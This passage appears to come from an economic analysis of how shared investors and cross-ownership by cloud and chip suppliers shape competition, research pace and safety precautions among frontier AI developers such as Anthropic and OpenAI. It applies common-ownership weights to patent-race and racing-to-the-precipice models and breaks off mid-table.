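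The Wall Street Journal also included SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which bought xAI, the maker of the Grok models, in 2026. Of the more than 700 investors with a stake in at least one of SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic, more than 30 hold shares in all three, Herald Business reports. They include Founders Fund, Sequoia Capital, Coatue Management and T. Rowe Price. Some of them bought SpaceX shares long before it owned an AI developer, so their holdings don't show that they set out to back three rivals.

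Press reports describe investment in rival AI developers as the end of a venture capital taboo. The taboo was never absolute, as NEA's two obesity-drug startups show, but investors' stakes are now smaller. Accel owned 11.4% of Facebook when it went public, and Benchmark owned 11% of Uber. Each had a partner on the company's board. Large Anthropic backers such as Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed and Iconiq own as little as 1%, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic and OpenAI share at least 95 investors* (2026). Facebook raised $2.4 billion before its listing, while Anthropic has raised more than $130 billion, so even a very large investment now buys a small share of the company.

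An investor's stakes in rival developers can also differ greatly. Altimeter Capital has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI but has called OpenAI its biggest bet ever, according to Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026).

Index funds are only now starting to invest in Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026 and will join the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December under the same fast-track rules that SpaceX used earlier in the year (MarketWatch, *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100*, 2026). Funds with over $800 billion in assets track that index, which also includes Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet. One estimate is that these funds will buy roughly $6 billion of Anthropic shares (Inquisitr, *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected*, 2026). Parekh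 (2026), in *AI*, cites a JPMorgan forecast of more than $12 billion.

At Anthropic's listing valuation of $1.5 trillion, those sums would buy 0.4% and 0.8% of the company. The funds' share should grow, because companies like these sell only a small part of their stock at first. Cambridge Associates, an investment adviser, expects the companies' weight in the indexes to increase as more shares become available to trade. OpenAI may list in 2027, and index funds would then own shares in it too.

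### What the large technology companies own

The biggest stakes belong to companies that do business with the developers. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic at its listing and Google owned 13.4%, according to prospectus figures reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon also has notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted them all into shares.

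Seven chip and cloud suppliers bought $26 billion of Anthropic stock alongside the public offering. Google and Nvidia each committed $10 billion, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), and the other five, including Microsoft, bought the rest. Nvidia's $10 billion bought just under 1% of Anthropic.

The New York Times article lists the same four companies as shareholders in OpenAI. Microsoft's stake was about 27% when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Amazon has invested a combined $33 billion in the two developers, according to the Wall Street Journal.

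| Company | Stake in Anthropic | Stake in OpenAI | Sells to developers | Own models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | Yes, size not public | Cloud computing, chips | Nova |
| Google | 13.4% | Yes, by the New York Times's account | Cloud computing, chips | Gemini |
| Microsoft | Joined the $26 billion purchase | About 27% in October 2025 | Cloud computing | MAI |
| Nvidia | At least $10 billion | Yes, size not public | Chips | Nemotron |

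### Three ways to gain from a developer's success

A purely financial investor, such as Coatue, gains only when its shares rise in value. If it owns the same fraction of OpenAI and of Anthropic, it doesn't care which of them wins a given customer, and it loses money when they spend to take customers from each other. The formula for κ describes this kind of shareholder.

A supplier also earns money from what the developers spend, even when the spending produces no return. Anthropic has promised Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing capacity. If Anthropic rented another $10 billion of computing from Google and got nothing useful out of it, Google's 13.4% stake would lose $1.34 billion. But at a hypothetical 30% profit margin on cloud services, Google would earn $3 billion on the sale and come out $1.66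 billion ahead, while a fund with the same stake would lose $1.34 billion. Google's gain would be smaller if it could have rented the same machines to somebody else.

κ misses this entirely, because it measures the value of a rival's profits and the supplier profits from the rival's costs. Nvidia's position is similar, except that it sells to nearly every developer. Shishene Jing, a former staff member of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), worries that when chips are scarce Nvidia could favour the developers it partly owns. Jing notes that no public evidence suggests it has done so.

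Google, Amazon and Microsoft are also suppliers, but they compete with the developers they hold stakes in. This is cross-ownership, and κ is easier to calculate than for a fund. Each dollar of Anthropic's profit is worth 13.4 cents to Google, so Google's κ towards Anthropic is about 0.13. Amazon's is about 0.15, and Microsoft's towards OpenAI was about 0.27 in October 2025. These weights don't depend on whether managers know or care what outside shareholders own, because the managers' own companies hold the stakes. The stakes are also hard to overlook. According to Lichtenberg, Amazon's private investments gained $62.9 billion between January and September 2026, mostly from Anthropic.

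Sales commissions give the cloud companies a further interest in Claude's sales. Customers who buy Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud marketplaces accounted for about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in those nine months, and the cloud company keeps a fee. If one of Google's cloud customers drops Claude for Gemini, Google gains a sale but loses the fee, and its Anthropic shares lose a little value. By contrast, Google collects the guaranteed payments, up to the promised amount, however well Claude sells, as long as Anthropic can pay. These payments therefore give Google an interest in Anthropic's survival but hardly any in its market share.

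A supplier can have a financial interest in a rival without owning shares in it. SpaceX agreed in 2026 to provide Anthropic with $45 billion of computing, although its own Grok models compete with Claude. Jing argues that the income could make SpaceX less inclined to compete directly with Anthropic, and that SpaceX could also use Anthropic's dependence as leverage.

### Who controls the developers

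The stakes of Amazon and Google give Anthropic little reason to weigh their interests in return, because their shares carry no votes. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes, and ordinary shareholders split the other 49.9%. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees, holds a second special share that lets the trustees elect a majority of the board. Neither special share carries any right to profits. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

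Outside investors also have little control over the other developers. In the 2025 reorganisation, OpenAI's non-profit foundation kept the power to appoint the company's board. Musk controls SpaceX, and the founders of Alphabet and Meta hold most of their companies' votes through special share classes.

Even before the listing, investors seem to have needed the founders more than the reverse. Around 2023 the investment firm Sound Ventures, which already owned part of OpenAI, wanted to back Anthropic and first got permission from the two companies' chief executives, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei.

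The venture firms in the drug studies could end a project by refusing to fund the next round. A single backer has much less power over a company with about 300 investors and, by Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, $131 billion in hand.

Investors can still attach conditions to their money. Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Such a condition pushes Anthropic to sell more, whereas an owner protecting Gemini's customers would want it to sell less. Computing may give investors more influence than funding does. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, six times its cash.

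### An illustrative κ

This example estimates the weight Anthropic would place on the profits of an invented rival. Amazon's and Google's stakes are real, the founders' stakes are approximate, and all the other figures are hypothetical.

| Shareholder | Share of Anthropic | Share of the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | 5% |
| Google | 13.4% | none |
| Seven co-founders | 1.8% each | none |
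| 90 financial investors | 0.2% each | 0.2% each |
| Everyone else | negligible stakes | negligible stakes |

Proportional control counts Amazon's and Google's shares in full even though they carry no votes, so

κ = (0.146 × 0.05 + 90 × 0.002²) / (0.146² + 0.134² + 7 × 0.018² + 90 × 0.002²) = 0.00766 / 0.0419 = 0.18.

The 90 shared investors have little effect on κ, which would be 0.176 without them instead of 0.183. If Amazon sold its stake in the rival, κ would drop to 0.01, although the two companies would still share 90 investors. The number of shared investors is therefore almost useless as a guide to κ without the size of each one's stake and of the stakes held by everyone else.

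κ is low here because the large owners hold little or nothing in the rival. Small stakes alone do not guarantee a low κ. If Amazon, Google and the founders sold all their shares to thousands of small investors, κ would rise to 1, as it did when firm A's founder sold out in the first example.

Now suppose the founders make all the decisions. They own none of the rival, so the numerator and κ are both 0, whatever the other shareholders own. Given the actual voting rights, a κ of 0 is closer to the truth than 0.18.

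This arrangement may change. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. That alone would not weaken their control, but their special share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it. Amazon's and Google's nonvoting shares also gain votes when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them, so index funds that bought them would be able to vote.

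The formula is undefined for the Trust if the trustees own no shares in either company, because the Trust's special share earns nothing from Anthropic and both the numerator and the denominator are then zero. These trustees would have no financial reason to want either Anthropic or its rival to profit. They would use their power according to how they interpret the Trust's purpose.

### What the cloud partnerships allow

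An investor without votes can still obtain rights and information by contract. In *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, FTC staff (2025) studied three such relationships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They used internal documents up to September 2024 and concealed many company names, so readers often can't tell which partnership a finding concerns.

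The rights varied, and most did not give control. At least one cloud company's executives could consult with or advise the developer. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person was a director of both companies for over three years.

Some contracts affected product launches. One effectively prevented a developer from releasing a new model through its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud. Internal documents also showed that at least some of the five companies in the study saw a full takeover of a developer by its cloud partner as possible. A takeover would raise κ to 1.

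The partners shared much more information than a shareholder normally gets. Several cloud companies had access to their partner's models, development methods and finances, and one saw weekly revenue trends. In at least one partnership, engineers from one company worked inside the other, which one participant called "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. One cloud company planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. A document quoted in the FTC's summary describes a partnership as a quicker way to learn the "art" of refining models.

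In return, the developers got discounted computing, technical help and a say in the design of new chips. But knowledge about building models flowed mainly from developer to investor. In the cost-cutting model, this means the spillover β was high in one direction, and contracts had created much of that spillover.

One finding comes close to showing an effect of κ. Executives at a cloud company agreed in a meeting that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they had already invested in a developer. A part-owner that counted the developer's success partly as its own would reason this way, but so would a company that had found a cheaper supplier. All three cloud companies also continued to build their own models.

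FTC staff did not present the report as a formal economic or legal analysis, and the contracts have changed since 2024, but the concern about information remains. Anthropic warns in its 2026 prospectus that its cloud partners may learn things about its operations that help their competing products, and may prioritize the computing needs of other developers they have invested in.

Since the study, Amazon and Microsoft have each also bought shares in the developer that the other backed. Either company could now learn something from one developer that would be useful to the other developer, although no public evidence shows that this has happened. A developer can hide the timing and scale of a training run from a venture fund much more easily than from the company whose computers are running it.

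## Whether shared owners would slow or speed AI development

If frontier AI developers gave substantial weight to one another's profits, say κ = 0.5 (the true figure is probably much lower), economic models would give conflicting predictions about the pace of development. In these models, shared owners slow a patent race, increase cost-cutting research if enough of it reaches rivals, and can bring forward the first entry into a new market. Which prediction fits AI depends largely on how closely the developers' AI models compete and how much one developer's research benefits the others. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 are compatible with either a slowdown or a speedup. The case for a slowdown is strongest if the developers race mainly against each other, and weaker if a serious rival has other owners or if the shared owners also have stakes in AI's suppliers and customers.

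### How closely the models compete

The best sales data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software companies can switch between most developers' models by changing one line of text. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked 358 versions of models sold there between February 2024 and October 2026. The median frontier version lost half its revenue share within twelve weeks of its launch period, and 96% within a year. Newer models from other developers took about four-fifths of the lost share.

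Customers left the old models because rivals released better ones. The old models had not become worse, and their prices had hardly changed. Developers rarely cut the list price of a model already on sale, but new releases lowered the price of a given level of capability by about 70% a year.

Earlier evidence shows more customer loyalty. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mainly took customers from older versions. Different models led in different uses, and more than half of firms relied on a single model in any given month. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured intelligence, yet handled under 30% of traffic. *State of AI* (2026) also found that large differences in cost had little effect on demand.

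The two explanations are partly compatible. When Zhang and colleagues assume that versions from the same developer are closer substitutes for each other, the developer's own newer versions account for about a third of the lost share rather than 10% to 14%. Rivals remain the larger cause of the decline.

Loyalty to closed models may also be fading. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists accumulated chat history among the obstacles to switching, but also reports that closed models from the four leading US developers made up only 23% of OpenRouter's traffic by July 2026. All closed models together had about 80% between May and September 2025. However, the four developers' traffic was still growing in absolute terms, and traffic overstates the importance of cheap models, which process a lot of text for little revenue.

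These figures allow a rough estimate of product similarity, a. Zhang and colleagues' calibration gives three leading developers 27% of the market each and everything else 19%. In their demand model, customers who leave one supplier divide among the others in proportion to market share, so 74% (0.54/0.73) of those who leave one leading developer go to the other two. The cost-cutting model gives the same share if a is about 0.6.

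A reasonable range is 0.4 to 0.9. The top of the range suits programming, where a frontier version's share halves in nine weeks, but in translation its share does not fall in the first year. OpenRouter's customers also switch more readily than most, since the data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use ChatGPT directly.

### How much research reaches rivals

Developers publish some of their methods, hire each other's staff and study each other's products. They can also train a model to imitate the answers of a rival's model, which is called distillation. No study directly measures the technology spillover, β, between frontier developers, but several provide clues.

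*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that, among models below the frontier, advances shared across the industry and those specific to one developer matter equally for getting more capability from the same amount of computing. If three equal developers each owed half of their progress to their own research and half to the other two, β would be 0.5. If universities and other outsiders produced half of the shared advances, β would fall to 0.25.

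The same paper finds that efficiency gains matter less at the frontier, so scale plays a larger role. Money spent on a bigger training run mostly buys computing that a rival can't reuse, so β would be lower at the frontier. The paper appeared in February 2026, and if better methods have become more important since then, more of the research could spill over to rivals.

The speed at which rivals catch up puts an upper limit on spillovers, because rivals also catch up through their own research. Zhang and colleagues studied 47 cases in which a release greatly improved a developer's position relative to the leading group. On average, 35% of the resulting lead disappeared within six months and 61% within a year, although the estimate is imprecise, with a 90% interval of 16% to 76% for the one-year figure.

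Timing further reduces the value of what rivals learn from a model, because much of it reaches them after the weeks when the model's revenue share is highest. At the average rate, rivals close only about 16% of a lead in twelve weeks, by which time a frontier version has lost half of its revenue share.

Open-weight developers have also been catching up. Between early 2024 and spring 2026, the capability gap between the best open-weight model and the frontier fell from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations. The frontier advanced by about one standard deviation a year, so the lag fell from roughly nine months to four and a half.

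Staff moves are harder to measure. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) finds that AI specialists who change jobs raise productivity at their new employer, especially if they come from companies with few layers of management and a habit of experimenting. It does not study frontier developers in particular, but former OpenAI staff founded several of OpenAI's closest rivals, including Anthropic, so some of its knowledge must have left with them.

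Developers also work to keep β down. In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing it as confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

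*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that METR received access to Anthropic's training methods, computing use, internal test scores and forecasts. If Anthropic was right about how valuable this information would be to others, full disclosure would create a large spillover. The actual spillover is smaller because Anthropic kept the information secret. Similarly, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that forecasts in which smaller developers catch up with the frontier usually assume that better methods reach everyone, and that these developers would catch up more slowly if the leaders kept their methods to themselves.

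Together, these clues support a β between 0.15 and 0.5, though the width of that range is more certain than either endpoint.

### Putting the numbers into the sign condition

In the cost-cutting model, making an AI model more valuable to customers has the same effect as making it cheaper to run. Research rises with κ if β exceeds a/(2 + a(n − 1)). With three developers and an a of 0.6, this threshold is 0.19. It is 0.14 if a is 0.4 and 0.24 if a is 0.9. Most of the plausible range for β is above all three thresholds, so on this test a κ of 0.5 would probably increase research.

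That result relies on developers choosing how much to sell and letting the market set the price, but AI companies post prices. When developers set prices in the model, moving from separate ownership to κ = 0.5 increases research if β exceeds 0.12, whether a is 0.4 or 0.6.

But posted prices rarely change after a launch, and customers respond to capability. This makes business stealing more direct than in either version. Suppose prices stay fixed, and each rival gains a fraction β of one developer's improvement. In Zhang and colleagues' demand model, a rival with market share s is better off on balance only if

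β > s / (1 − (n − 1)s).

For three developers with 27% each, the threshold is 0.27/0.46, or 0.59. Shared ownership would then reduce research across the whole plausible range.

Customers may also use a better model more, which benefits rivals that learn from the improvement. Zhang and colleagues assume that they do. The condition becomes

β > θs / (1 + θ(1 − (n − 1)s)),

where θ, estimated at 2.74, measures how strongly capability attracts customers. The threshold falls to 0.33, near the middle of the range.

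The last row of the table uses the July 2026 traffic figure, treating the four leading US developers as equal.

| Assumption | κ = 0.5 raises research if β exceeds |
|---|---|
| Developers choose quantities | 0.19 |
| Developers choose prices | 0.12 |
| Prices fixed, customers only change supplier | 0.59 |
| Prices fixed, customers also use better models more | 0.33 |
| As above, but four developers share 23% of the market | 0.05 |

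The threshold in the last row is close to zero because these developers would take most of their new customers from other companies, so shared owners would lose little from business stealing. This figure is probably too low, because closed models tend to win the high-value work and open models the cheap, high-volume work. A customer leaving one leading developer is therefore more likely to switch to another leading developer than traffic shares imply.

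Shared owners could therefore either slow or speed AI development. Three of the five rows point to more research over most or all of the plausible range, one points to less, and one could go either way. Knowing where a developer's new customers come from would help as much as better estimates of β.

### Reasons to slow down

All these calculations treat research as a steady flow of improvements. If there is a large prize for one breakthrough, the patent race is a better model. In that model, a κ of 0.5 reduced each firm's discovery rate by 34%, because shared owners care less about which company wins.

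In ordinary competition for customers, a developer's gain also comes partly at its rivals' expense. Based on Zhang and colleagues' figures, an improvement that raises one developer's profit by $1 costs the other two developers about $0.49. If rivals learned nothing from the improvement, a developer that gave their profits half the weight of its own (κ = 0.5) would value it about a quarter less than a separately owned developer would.

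Zhang and colleagues also model a contest over when to release new versions. The frontier advances at a fixed pace, and two developers choose each month whether to pay for a release that brings their product up to date. The table shows how many releases each developer makes per year.

| Cost of a release, as % of annual market revenue | 0.4 | 0.6 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate owners | 6 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
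| Joint profit maximised (κ = 1) | 4 | 3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Best for customers and developers together | 12 | 12 | 4 | 4 |

In the model, full common ownership cuts releases by a quarter to a third when they are cheap and by about a tenth when they are expensive. However, the model treats frontier progress as given, so it predicts that customers wait longer for new AI models, not that laboratories discover less.

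The distinction between slowing research and slowing releases matters because developers already use models internally that they have not released. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) describes an older case in which the American telephone monopoly AT&T invented an answering machine and a speakerphone but held them back for fear of harming its existing business. Shared ownership could likewise lead developers to hold back AI products while continuing the research behind them.

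Shared owners could also save a lot of money. Zhang and colleagues estimate that at least three-quarters of annual spending on model versions replaces capability that competitors have made obsolete. To an owner of all the competitors, much of this spending looks like waste, although customers benefit because each replacement is better than the last. If two developers train similar models with similar methods, cancelling one training run might save a lot of money while slowing progress at the frontier very little.

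Venture investors in drug startups went further and stopped funding a lagging project when another of their companies pulled ahead. A lagging AI company may already have little reason to continue, even without shared owners. In a version of Zhang and colleagues' model where developers choose how much to invest, a separately owned developer that falls 0.3 standard deviations behind invests almost nothing because the frontier keeps moving away, so shared ownership would change little. But real companies that fall behind often keep spending in the hope of catching up. A shared owner with enough control could stop them, though no single venture firm has that much control over OpenAI or Anthropic.

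### Reasons to speed up

A shared owner would want Anthropic's rivals to have the information that Anthropic withheld from METR's report, if they would gain more from it than Anthropic would lose. Pooling such information would raise β and save each developer from repeating the others' experiments.

The developers restrict this channel. In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly gave investors a list of rivals he didn't want them to back. Altman later denied threatening to exclude those investors from future funding rounds, according to *With AI, investor loyalty is (almost) dead*. But he acknowledged telling them that anyone who made "non-passive investments" in rivals would stop receiving OpenAI's confidential information. An investor is therefore not supposed to have both influence at a rival and inside information from OpenAI, which pooling would require.

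Sharing computing power requires less trust than sharing research methods. When SpaceX supplies computing power to Anthropic, it gives up capacity it could have used for its own models. Jing points out that SpaceX may also learn about Anthropic's research, so the arrangement could spread knowledge as well as computing power. But the two companies did this through a commercial contract and didn't need common owners.

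Shared owners might also move money to whichever developer was ahead. Whether this speeds up research depends on how quickly the returns to research spending diminish. In the patent-race example, a discovery rate of h costs h²/2 a year. With two equal laboratories, moving one's whole budget to the other reduces their combined discovery rate by 29%. To make up for this, the leader would have to do the same research at half the cost.

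Large training runs may be an exception. If a new capability appears only above a certain scale, two developers that each have half the necessary computing power will both miss it, while one developer with all of it may succeed. Shared owners who concentrated their funds in one developer would then advance the frontier, but only one team would be making the attempt.

Preemption is the least convincing reason to expect faster progress. Shared ownership leads the first firm to enter earlier only because that firm expects its rival to stay out for longer. Frontier AI developers rarely have a market to themselves for long. In Zhang and colleagues' data, a leading model faced a comparable release from another developer more than once every two weeks over its life, and Anthropic's frontier versions typically arrived one week after a rival's. The prospect of a longer monopoly could speed up the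 leader only if shared owners persuaded nearly all possible followers to wait.

### Owners of suppliers and customers

Broad funds own shares in AI developers, in the chip makers and cloud companies that profit from research spending, and in thousands of companies that use AI. Whether they would benefit from faster or slower development therefore depends on their whole portfolio.

Customers matter because they keep part of the benefit of a better model. In Zhang and colleagues' calibration, the improvement that earns its developer $1 and costs its rivals $0.49 also gives customers about $0.67 of benefit that they don't pay for. Consider three investors who want to maximise the value of everything they own:

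| The investor owns equal fractions of | Gain for each $1 the innovator earns |
|---|---|
| The innovator only | $1.00 |
| All three developers | $0.51 |
| All three developers and all their customers | $1.17 |

The fund that owns everything has more reason to want the research than an investor who owns only the innovator. Its interest in customers outweighs business stealing only if it captures at least 74% of the customers' gain, after scaling for the size of its stake in the developers.

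A stock-market fund may not reach that level, because many AI users are households, private companies or foreign firms. Listed companies that compete will also pass some of the gain on to customers through lower prices. So a broad fund wants faster progress than a fund that holds only AI developers does, but not necessarily faster than separate owners would choose. Zhang and colleagues' calculation also leaves out the risk of accidents, which matters particularly to a fund that owns the whole economy.

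The effect of owning suppliers is easier to predict. Suppose that, in the patent race, 30% of research spending becomes profit for a chip or cloud company, and that the developers give this profit a weight of 0.5, as they do each other's profits. Research then costs the portfolio less than it costs the developer, so the slowdown from shared ownership shrinks from 34% to 26%.

The calculation assumes that the supplier would otherwise have sold less. When chips are scarce, a sale to one developer may just replace a sale to another, and higher demand helps the supplier only by raising prices. If Nvidia favoured the developers it partly owns, as Jing fears it might, it would speed them up and slow the others.

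### A rival outside the portfolio

Shared owners can restrain only the companies they own. Investors in American developers probably have little influence over Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and still less over a developer whose backer is a government. To see what such a rival does to the patent race, let it make the discovery at a fixed rate z, in which case the two commonly owned developers get nothing. The condition for each of them becomes

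V(r + z + (1 − κ)h) + (1 + κ)c(h) = c′(h)(r + z + 2h).

The outside rate z appears beside the discount rate r because the two developers again have a reason to hurry that doesn't depend on beating each other. If they are slow, the outsider may take the prize. Shared owners care about that loss just as much as separate owners do. With the same $1 billion prize and research costs as before, the results are:

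| Outside rival's discovery rate | None | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer's discovery rate, κ = 0 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Each developer's discovery rate, κ = 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Slowdown caused by shared ownership | 34% | 17% | 12% |
| Years until anyone makes the discovery, κ = 0 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Years until anyone makes the discovery, κ = 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
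| Outsider's chance of winning, κ = 0 | – | 24% | 38% |
| Outsider's chance of winning, κ = 0.5 | – | 28% | 41% |

An outside rival with a discovery rate of 0.5 halves the slowdown. It reduces the delay in the expected discovery date even more, because the outsider does not slow down. Shared ownership adds about four and a half months to the expected wait without an outsider, but less than one month with one. Owners also have less to gain from restraint, since κ = 0.5 raises the value of each developer by 16% without the outside rival and by 5% with it. If the owners also hold suppliers on the terms above, the slowdown with an outside rival falls to 7%.

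A fixed rate suits a state-backed developer that will keep going whatever its chances of profit, but a commercial rival might slow down when the others do. If the outsider chooses its own speed and has the same costs as the two commonly owned developers, κ = 0.5 slows those two by 14% and the outsider by only 2%.

The outside rival also makes it easier for shared ownership to speed up research. Without it, shared ownership speeds up research only if the losing developer receives more than 73% of what the winner does. With an outside discovery rate of 0.5, the threshold falls to 37%, because each developer now values the other's success as protection against the rival. If the loser receives $500 million, for example, κ = 0.5 slows each developer by 18% without the rival and speeds it up by 7% with it.

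This assumes that the developers gain nothing from the outsider's discovery. If they could copy it as easily as they copy each other, which an open-weight model might allow, the threshold would return to 73%. Shared owners therefore have a stronger reason to speed up when an outside rival keeps its work secret than when it publishes.

Knowledge also flows to the outsider. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) studies governments that restrain their own AI developers while a foreign rival continues at full speed. The rival starts six months behind and advances by doing its own research and learning from the leader. The further behind it is, the more it learns from the leader, and this learning stops if it overtakes.

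In a simplified version, suppose the follower's own research would move it forward at 60% of the leaders' original pace, and learning from the leaders supplies the rest, keeping it six months behind. If the leaders slow by 17%, the follower has less to learn and eventually slows to their new pace, but its lag shrinks from six months to about four. If they slow by more than 40%, the follower passes them. Shared owners who slowed the leaders would therefore also slow an imitator, though the leaders' lead would shrink. A rival that doesn't learn from the leaders would keep its speed.

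The leading American developers already recognise some common interests against outsiders. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that the two compete for customers but have both warned policymakers about the dangers of powerful open-weight models. Scrutiny of those models would benefit closed developers. Companies with κ = 0.5 would have reason to issue such warnings, but so would separately owned companies that face the same competitor and believe the same risks are real.

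### What shared investors have done so far

Investors have financed rapid growth at OpenAI and Anthropic, but the effect of the two companies sharing investors is harder to determine. OpenAI had raised more than $180 billion from about 230 investors by September 2026, more than Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Zhang and colleagues use estimates that put OpenAI's 2025 spending on computing for research and development at $8.3 billion, about twice the previous year's figure, and Anthropic's at $4.1 billion, nearly three times its previous year's figure.

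No shared investor is publicly known to have pressed either company to spend less, as SoftBank's founder did with its ride-hailing companies. Private pressure would be hard to detect, but if there was any, it didn't stop spending from growing very fast.

Concluding from this record that shared investors increased spending requires guessing what would have happened without them. Once venture firms dropped their rule against backing competitors, each developer could raise money from the other's investors. If those investors had been forced to choose, one or both companies might have raised less. But other investors might have filled the gap, since demand for the shares was strong and most of the shared stakes are small.

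Suppliers that invest in AI developers have had a clearer effect. Jing describes how Microsoft and Amazon in effect tied their investments in OpenAI and Anthropic to spending on their own clouds. OpenAI threatened antitrust action over requirements it considered too restrictive. Such terms directly encourage spending because the developer must use part of the investment to buy computing. However, this effect comes through each supplier's own sales and would exist even if no investor owned shares in more than one developer.

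Investors' motives are also uncertain. Tom Nicholas, a historian of venture capital at Harvard, told WIRED that few sophisticated investors seem convinced that one company will take the whole market, or know which one it would be. If several developers can prosper, the loser of a race still receives a good deal, and shared ownership may do little to slow the race or may even speed it up. If one developer will take everything and investors can't tell which, they have bought shares in a patent race, where a positive κ would make the developers slow down. Buying shares in both companies is sensible in either case, so the purchases alone do not show which kind of race investors expect.

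## Safety effort when developers race

A slower race between AI developers may be no safer. Developers can save money by training fewer models, but also by testing each one less before release. Extra time reduces the danger only if someone uses it to learn how to control the models. But a developer that worries less about losing to a rival may take more precautions even while the technology advances quickly. In the best-known theoretical model of how developers choose their precautions, a higher κ makes the winner's AI safer, but developers take fewer precautions when they are close together in the race or know more about each other's progress.

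### Trading precautions for speed

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that a company with rivals gains more from speed, so it invests less in responsible development, which pushes its rivals to do the same.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

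Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the best team leads the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by going below s − Δ. Winning is then worth just under s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore holds back as long as

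(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

If the leader took more precautions than this, the runner-up would cut its own and overtake. The leader gains nothing from taking fewer, so its safety level is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. This matches the paper's result for public information. With a lead of 0.2, it gives:

| | e = 1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's safety level | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
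| Chance of disaster | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| Value to the runner-up of overtaking | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Value to the runner-up of letting the leader win | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The last two rows are equal because the leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the runner-up to overtake.

### Enmity and κ

Shared ownership changes how much a team values a rival's success. If a losing team earns nothing itself, it values the rival's success at κ. So κ = 1 − e, and the table's columns correspond to κ values of 0, 0.5 and 0.8. This link is an inference, because Armstrong and colleagues write about trust and common aims, not shareholders.

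Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, similarly suggests letting rival countries buy shares in a leading AI company, partly because this may make them less willing to run a risky race. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add to Armstrong and colleagues' model a promise by the winner to donate part of its prize. If the winner gives away half, and firms value a donated dollar at 60 cents, an enmity of 1 falls to 0.625, which raises the leader's safety level in the example from 0.2 to 0.32. A κ of 0.375 would have the same effect.

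The e in Δ/e is the runner-up's, because the runner-up's behavior limits how much precaution the leader takes. In this model, a stake in a rival therefore improves safety only when its owner is behind. If Google were the runner-up to Anthropic, for example, its κ of about 0.13 would raise Anthropic's safety level from 0.2 to 0.23.

The link changes if the loser also earns something. When the loser earns a fraction L of the winner's profit,

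e = (1 − L)(1 − κ) / (1 + κL).

An L of 0.5 already lowers enmity to 0.5 under separate ownership, and a κ of 0.5 lowers it further to 0.2. This second drop raises the leader's safety level from 0.4 to 1.

### More teams and better information

A lead of 0.2 is only one possibility. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ, and calculate the average chance of disaster for three levels of knowledge. With μ = 1, their formulas give:

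| | κ = 0 | κ = 0.5 | κ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
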